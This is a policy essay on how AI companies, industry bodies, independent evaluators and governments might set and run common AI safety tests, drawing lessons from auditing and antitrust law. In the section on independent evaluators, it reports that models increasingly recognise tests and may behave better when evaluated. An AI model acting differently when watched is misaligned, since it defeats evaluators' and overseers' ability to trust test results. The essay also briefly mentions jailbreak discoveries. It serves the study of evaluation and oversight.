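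Good rules also need honest auditors. A company chooses and pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to upset it. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding debts. Until then, the audit profession had largely reviewed itself. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Congress also banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

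Accounting differs from the computing tests because the auditor has to see confidential records. The public gets the totals and the auditor's opinion, but not the customer contracts or what each product costs to make. A common measure of how fast an AI company is improving its models would need a similar arrangement.

### What competition law allows

Rivals who meet to discuss tests must also obey competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements to fix prices or divide up customers regardless of any benefits, but they usually judge technical standards by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

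Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, an agreement on a standard normally raises no problem if anyone affected may take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow the standard, and everyone can get access to it on fair terms.

| What rivals agree to do | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Use the same tasks, harness and scoring | low, if the process is open |
| Give confidential results to an independent tester | low, if the tester does not pass them to rivals |
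| Tell each other their prices or launch plans | high |
| Refuse to do business with a company that fails the test | high |
| Delay stronger models together | high without a law that permits it |

Two cases show how antitrust law limits agreements between rivals on standards and technology. In the 1980s makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring packed a standards meeting with their own supporters to keep plastic conduit out of a safety code. In 1988 the US Supreme Court ruled that they were not immune from an antitrust suit. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the agreement. AI companies could face a similar risk if they agreed on a safety test and then promised each other not to do better than the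 minimum.

Under antitrust law, an agreement between rivals to delay their models is harder to defend than an agreement on how to measure them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule that stopped its members from bidding against each other on price. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept the dangers of competition as a defence. AI companies that jointly delayed their models for safety might have to make much the same argument.

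The companies disagree with some of their critics, and perhaps with each other, about whether they need a new law. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants the US government to help coordinate common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company does not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a Senate bill whose narrow exemption for companies that share information about threats would probably not cover a joint slowdown.

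Companies do not appear to need an exemption to agree on tasks, a harness or the text on which they measure loss. Direct competitors have done this kind of work together for years through SPEC, the TPC and MLPerf. But the companies' worry about the law is reasonable when the agreement is a binding limit on training or releases.

### Which conditions AI meets

These industries reached agreement in different ways, but six conditions recur. AI met some of them by late 2026:

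| Condition | Example | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers or regulators act on the result | car buyers looked for stars | partly |
| A neutral organisation keeps the test | the TPC's auditors check results first | for chatbot safety, but not for the pace of progress |
| The test resists gaming | the TPC banned benchmark specials | poorly |
| Versions have dates or numbers | SPEC has replaced its main suite five times | yes, but they wear out quickly |
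| Companies can protect secrets | auditors see records that the public does not | for products more than for research |
| The law leaves room to cooperate | rivals jointly run MLPerf | for measurement, less clearly for a slowdown |

Demand is probably the most important condition, because it changes the payoffs in both models. If a large customer buys only from companies that publish results for test X, a company that prefers Y must still take X to win that customer. Governments can do the same. According to SPEC, the US Environmental Protection Agency made a SPEC tool a compulsory part of the Energy Star label for efficient servers in 2013. AI customers and analysts look at scores, but they mostly accept the ones that companies choose to publish. This is like the case in which buyers pay 60 for any untested product, and it gives weaker companies little reason to take a common test.

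Shared tests also cost money to maintain. Sinha and Croak called AI safety "a collective-action problem" and said that companies would have to contribute test data, engineers and funding together. Each company gains from a trusted test even if others pay for it, so each is tempted to contribute too little. MLCommons has overcome this problem well enough to run AILuminate, but no organisation has the same role in measuring the pace of AI development.

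The speed of progress is a bigger difference between AI and the older industries. SPEC's main suites lasted between three and eleven years, while an AI test can become too easy for leading models in months. Rivals would therefore have to agree on a procedure for replacing tasks instead of negotiating over each one.

A company can protect its secrets fairly easily when outsiders test a finished model, because they only need to send it tasks and read the answers. But measuring how much AI speeds up research requires looking at unreleased models, computing power and staff. ABC News reported in September that Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in letting outside evaluators work inside the company. This would meet part of the condition at those two companies. But Anthropic removed much of the best evidence from METR's public report on its research, so the companies would still have to agree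 on which totals every evaluator may publish.

Companies that expect to lose from a common measure may also resist it, as carmakers did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have discussed a standards body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes it as modelled on the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against the idea. His opposition may mean that Meta expects to do badly, but a company may also object because its rivals would write the rules.

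### Agreeing on the wrong test

A test that every company accepts may be too easy. The TPC relaxed its time limit, and MLPerf started with a small set of tests to attract more participants. Both choices were defensible, because a strict test is useless if nobody takes it. But AI companies could use the same reasoning to leave out tests their models do badly on. Euro NCAP avoided this problem because it did not need manufacturers' consent to set its standard.

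Leading companies may instead make the test too demanding for others, or demanding in ways that suit their own products. Mills cites critics who suspect that the safety rules OpenAI and Anthropic support are partly designed to protect the two companies from smaller rivals. In a milder example from the AI hardware market, Nvidia is helping to define a new MLPerf test of how AI services perform under real traffic, and The Decoder notes that this plays to Nvidia's strengths. The test may still be good, since customers care about real traffic, and Nvidia can spare more engineers for the work than a start-up can.

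Open membership and published reasons for each choice would reduce this risk. Companies could also agree on the tasks before they see any results, as SPEC's engineers tried to do. A common fund could pay for small companies' tests. In the disclosure model, cutting the cost from 15 to below 10 would be enough for firm 50 to take part, and buyers would then know the quality of all four products.

Competition between testers can also lower standards. Suppose one tester passes 30% of products, another passes 90%, and customers treat the two certificates as equal. If a pass is worth $1 million to a company, the average company expects to gain $300,000 from the strict tester and $900,000 from the lenient one. The lenient tester can charge almost $600,000 more and still be the better choice for that company. Strict testers then have to relax their standards or find another source of income.

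A lenient tester is probably the hardest of these problems to detect. If a test is too easy, anyone can see that every leading model scores near the top. If it favours one company, rivals have a reason to complain, as they did at the TPC. But a company that passes because its tester was lenient has no reason to complain, and its certificate looks the same as one from a strict tester. Enron's investors, for example, discovered how unreliable its audits were only when the company was already collapsing.

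## Who sets and runs the common tests

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, have promised the White House that they will hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and may profit from stricter rules, but the question is fair because a company that picks and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

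### Four arrangements

Companies can run an agreed method themselves, set up an industry body, hand the work to independent evaluators, or leave it to state institutes. In their usual forms, these arrangements differ as follows:

| | Companies with an agreed method | Industry body | Independent evaluators | State institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the test | the companies, or academics | members and staff | the evaluators | the institute |
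| Who runs it | each company | the body, or auditors it approves | the evaluators | the institute |
| Who pays | each company | members | donors, governments or companies | taxpayers |
| Who sees the evidence | the company | the body | the evaluators, often under a confidentiality agreement | the institute and other agencies |
| Who can refuse publication | each company | the body, or a company that declines the test | the company, if the contract lets it redact | the government, or the company if testing is voluntary |

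Different kinds of organizations often share the work on a test. AILuminate, for example, comes from an industry consortium, but outside suppliers wrote its prompts. A company may also be best placed to write a test that needs rare expertise or close knowledge of its systems. Its conflict of interest is smaller if someone else then runs the test on every company's models.

Independent testing can lose its benefits if the company being tested can block publication. Suppose an evaluator runs ten safety tests on a model, which passes seven and fails three. If the company can withhold the failures, the public sees only the seven passes and doesn't know that the other tests took place. If the evaluator may always publish a list of the tests it ran, the public also sees that three results are missing, and buyers can treat that as a bad sign. Before starting work, an evaluator should therefore insist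 on at least the right to publish this list.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The main industry body for frontier safety is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. Amazon and Meta joined later. According to the Forum's *Annual Report*, its board has six members, one from each company. To join, a firm must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work, and intends to contribute. Customers, universities and safety groups therefore have no vote, although the Forum consults outside experts.

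The Forum is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. It also manages what remains of the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme paid for by the four founders and philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, an average of about $400,000 each. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test.

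In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Under it, a company that discovers a new jailbreak can warn its rivals. This is useful but doesn't give outsiders comparable scores. The Forum mostly writes guidance, and its members still test their own models. They have nearly the same biosafety threshold, for instance, but no common baseline for measuring models against it. The Forum sees outside assessments as a complement to the companies' tests, partly because an outsider can confirm that a company's methods measure the right thing.

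### The planned standards authority

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release, as Deutscher (2026) reported in July in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*. Its funding would have to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", so that it could hire leading experts and afford enough computing power.

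The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body before Amodei called for joint testing and auditing on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By late September the companies had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. According to Stan, its standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors.

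The companies' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for US brokerage firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Its members fund it, but the law requires most firms that deal with the public to join, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. The AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but they changed the plan after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

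Without that backing, the Authority would do similar work to FINRA but have less power. A brokerage that FINRA expels can no longer do business with the public, while an AI company could leave the Authority and keep selling its models. Reports of the plan do not explain what the Authority could do to a company that broke its rules.

Smaller companies also worry about who would control the Authority. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs rules but disputes who should write them and whose interests they should protect. The Authority could partly address this objection by giving small companies, customers and outside scientists a majority of the votes on its standards.

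The companies had apparently not launched the Authority by early December. Meanwhile, the White House agreement has created demand for the auditors the Authority was supposed to certify. If the companies keep to both timetables, they may have to hire auditors before anyone has decided what qualifications an auditor needs.

### Independent evaluators

A May 2026 proposal would have outside non-profits, rather than AI companies, run every benchmark that a company cites when it releases a model. Separate organisations might cover coding, biology and cybersecurity. The company would choose the benchmarks and give the evaluator access to the model at least a week before release. The evaluator would commit to publishing the results at launch. It could also run one company's private tests on other companies' models without revealing the questions.

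Companies, governments and donors would share the cost, no evaluator would depend on a single funder, and companies would have no seats on the evaluators' boards. Suppose an evaluator spends $10 million a year. If one company provided $6 million of that, the staff would know that most of them would lose their jobs if the company left. If ten funders provided $1 million each, the evaluator could offend one of them and risk only a tenth of its budget.

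The plan would make scores on the same benchmark much easier to compare, but companies could still choose benchmarks on which their models score well. In 2025, 63% of the benchmarks in launch announcements appeared in only one company's announcements, and that would have been true even if an outsider had run them. The evaluators could require a core set of tests for every model and let companies add others.

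A week is also too short for some tests, such as METR's time horizon, which takes one to two weeks or more to measure. And the model a company submits may differ from the one it releases, so the evaluator could rerun some tests on the public version. A drop from 80% to 74% on 500 tasks would be hard to explain by chance, so the company would have to say what had changed.

The proposal's supporters expect the first company that accepts outside testing to gain a reputation for openness, which would make its rivals' refusals stand out. This unravelling argument depends on customers noticing. Governments and large businesses could speed up the unravelling by signing big contracts only for models that outsiders have tested.

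Safety tests often require more access than the ability to send a model questions. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need deeper access because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better in them. It wants this to include "white-box" access, which lets evaluators examine what happens inside a model as well as what it writes. With it, they might find signs that a model suspects it is being tested, even if the model never says so.

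Greater access also increases the risks to both the developer and the evaluator. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a developer wants to protect its model and an evaluator wants to protect its hidden questions. Unless an arrangement protects both, the developer may see the questions and train on them, or the model may be exposed to theft.

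Evaluators without a company agreement have a harder time. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research* reviewed the policies of seven large AI companies. Researchers usually need an account, which the company can restrict, and many companies block the kinds of requests a safety researcher would want to test. This means a company can stop unwelcome research without having to forbid its publication.

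By September 2026, key AI companies had promised outside evaluators access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that access is not enough and asks how to make the results useful. METR's assessment of Anthropic supports this argument, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Evaluators can have access to a company and still fail to produce evidence, even when nobody redacts anything. If two evaluators each spend six weeks at a different company, interview the staff and conclude that it monitors its AI agents "adequately", nobody can tell which company does it better. If they instead planted the same 100 harmful actions in both companies' records and counted how many each company caught, they would get two comparable figures, such as 92 and 71, that reveal few trade secrets. Before the work begins, the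 evaluators and companies should therefore agree on the question, the test and which figures to publish.

### State institutes

State institutes do not depend on the companies for money, and several have begun to agree on methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) was formed in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

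Members met in San Diego in 2025, alongside the machine learning conference NeurIPS. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and fit the test conditions to the purpose. They should check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts, and describe each evaluation separately. Their main findings should make sense to non-specialists. Their results should include uncertainty estimates and hold in realistic conditions, and their tests should account for different languages and cultures.

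The members and the companies they met left five questions open:

- whether every evaluation should start from a theory of how the measured quality could lead to harm
- what to test first when money, staff and time are short
- which details to publish and which to keep back
- how much a standard report template should vary between kinds of test
- how to test whole AI systems and not only models

These principles would improve most published evaluations, but they do not make results comparable. Suppose one institute wants to know the most that a model can do and gives it 100 million tokens per task. Another wants to know how it performs in ordinary use and gives it 2 million. Both could follow all eight principles and publish very different scores for the same model. To compare models across borders, the institutes would also have to choose the same tasks and conditions.

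The UK became the network's coordinator for 2026 and promised more detailed guidance. The network's July advice on running evaluations and Canada's list of minimum disclosures, which partly covers what to publish, have since supplied some of it. But neither document settles how to interpret a result, so two governments could follow both and still disagree about whether the same score shows that a model is dangerous.

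Governments also need access to the models they test. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that would let US national security agencies see the companies' most capable cyber systems before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that taking part is voluntary and that the government cannot block a launch. A company that expects a bad result can therefore withhold its model, just as it can decline a private test.

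### What recent commitments and bills require

In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Most of what governments and companies have agreed since then is weaker. The main texts give testing the following roles:

| Commitment or bill | Role of testing | Legal force in early December 2026 |
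|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | an outside auditor checks each company's internal controls | voluntary, with no penalty announced |
| Paris Call | outside testing "where appropriate", and shared alerts about serious incidents | voluntary, with no deadlines or common risk limits |
| EU Code of Practice | outside evaluators get "appropriate" access | voluntary, but a way to comply with binding law |
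| FRONTIER Act, revised | federal evaluations without binding federal safety standards | proposed |
| MONITOR Act | approval before an advanced model's release | proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | government evaluators inside the companies | discussion draft |

The six companies signed the Accord with Trump on 29 September. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company promised "robust internal controls", an independent auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment.

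Auditing a company's controls is different from measuring its models with a common test. Suppose company A delays a release if its model succeeds in 20% of simulated cyberattacks, company B does so at 50%, and each uses its own set of attacks. Both companies' auditors could truthfully report that the controls work, but company B may be accepting far more risk, or its test may just be easier. To find out which, the auditors would have to run the same test on both models.

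*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the White House published on 3 December. By the end of the year, each company should form a team to monitor model safety, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for completing an audit. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) points out that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses a date.

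A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the Accord. Its charter, adopted on 15 October 2026, gives it until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force has commissioned a study of AI risks and is building a system for companies to report hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

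Incident reports could also become a common measure, but only with a correction for how hard each company looks for incidents. If two companies each have 100 incidents in a year, and one detects 80 and the other 20, the more careful company will appear four times as dangerous. The task force could avoid punishing careful companies by publishing estimated detection rates beside the counts.

TNW reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, joined the Paris Call on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Call adds little to what the companies already did, because signatories promise to allow outside testing only "where appropriate" and can decide that a particular test is inappropriate.

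The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and the European Commission can fine companies that break the Act. The Code of Practice describes one way to comply, which includes giving outside evaluators appropriate access, but it leaves "appropriate" largely undefined. In practice, evaluators often get limited access, little technical information and too little time. The EU has the strongest legal basis for a common test, but it still has to settle many of the details that make scores comparable.

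The US bills would create a similar basis. Transformer reported in December that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much the government would see. Under the SAFE AI Act, public evaluators would work inside the companies, which could give them the kind of evidence that METR saw at Anthropic. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised FRONTIER Act adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement. A regulator would need a measure of AI R&D acceleration to apply that category, and the companies have not agreed on one.

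### Self-regulation or public authority

One argument for self-regulation is that the companies know their models best, have the computing power for large tests, and can pay the salaries that testers of frontier models command. Trump defended self-policing by saying that the models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily. Hassabis's argument for industry funding also suggests that a poorly funded public tester would miss things.

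Supporters of public authority can reply that governments can hire experts. The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, so a state body can find weaknesses that matter to a leading company. Industry could also fund testing without controlling it if a government charged every large AI company a fee and gave the money to a testing body whose staff the companies do not choose.

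The better argument for self-regulation is that AI changes faster than legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer. METR's time horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months. If that trend continued, the time horizon would grow 32-fold in those 18 months, and a law that named particular benchmarks would be out of date before it took effect.

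But a law can require companies to take whatever tests a specialised body currently uses, and let that body replace the tasks in them. US accounting rules already work much this way. Self-regulation has not been especially fast here either. Hassabis proposed a testing body in July, and by December it had apparently not opened.

Hashim and colleagues think US states may act sooner than Congress. In November, a report commissioned by California's governor recommended that the state gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. The governor-elect has promised to work on the recommendations with the legislature starting in January. One state could move quickly, but if several adopted different tests, companies would again have scores that nobody could compare. States could avoid this by accepting results from the same outside evaluators.

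Self-regulation is weakest on independence. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump expects the companies to be "policing each other". Rivals do police each other when one company's inflated score takes sales from another, as the computer makers showed at the TPC. They have less reason to complain about a safety test that is too easy for all of them. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argues that the public bears the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions and that only regulation and legal liability can reduce the risks.

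Public testers can lose their independence too. Trump has called warnings about AI's risks "hoaxes", and a government that holds that view may press its testing institute to withhold a bad result. Hashim and colleagues consider the federal executive too capricious to rely on. A testing body therefore needs legal protection from ministers as well as from companies, including a fixed budget and a duty to publish its results.

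Legislators should probably decide who must take a test and what they must publish, while a specialised body outside the companies' control chooses the tasks. The main danger when each company hires its own evaluator is that evaluators can win customers by being lenient. Companies could remove this incentive by paying into a common fund that assigns an evaluator to each model.

The US government could start requiring common tests without a new law. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing rules on procurement, performance measurement and evidence-based policy give agencies the authority to evaluate AI systems throughout their use. An agency could make a standard outside test a condition of its next contract and repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.
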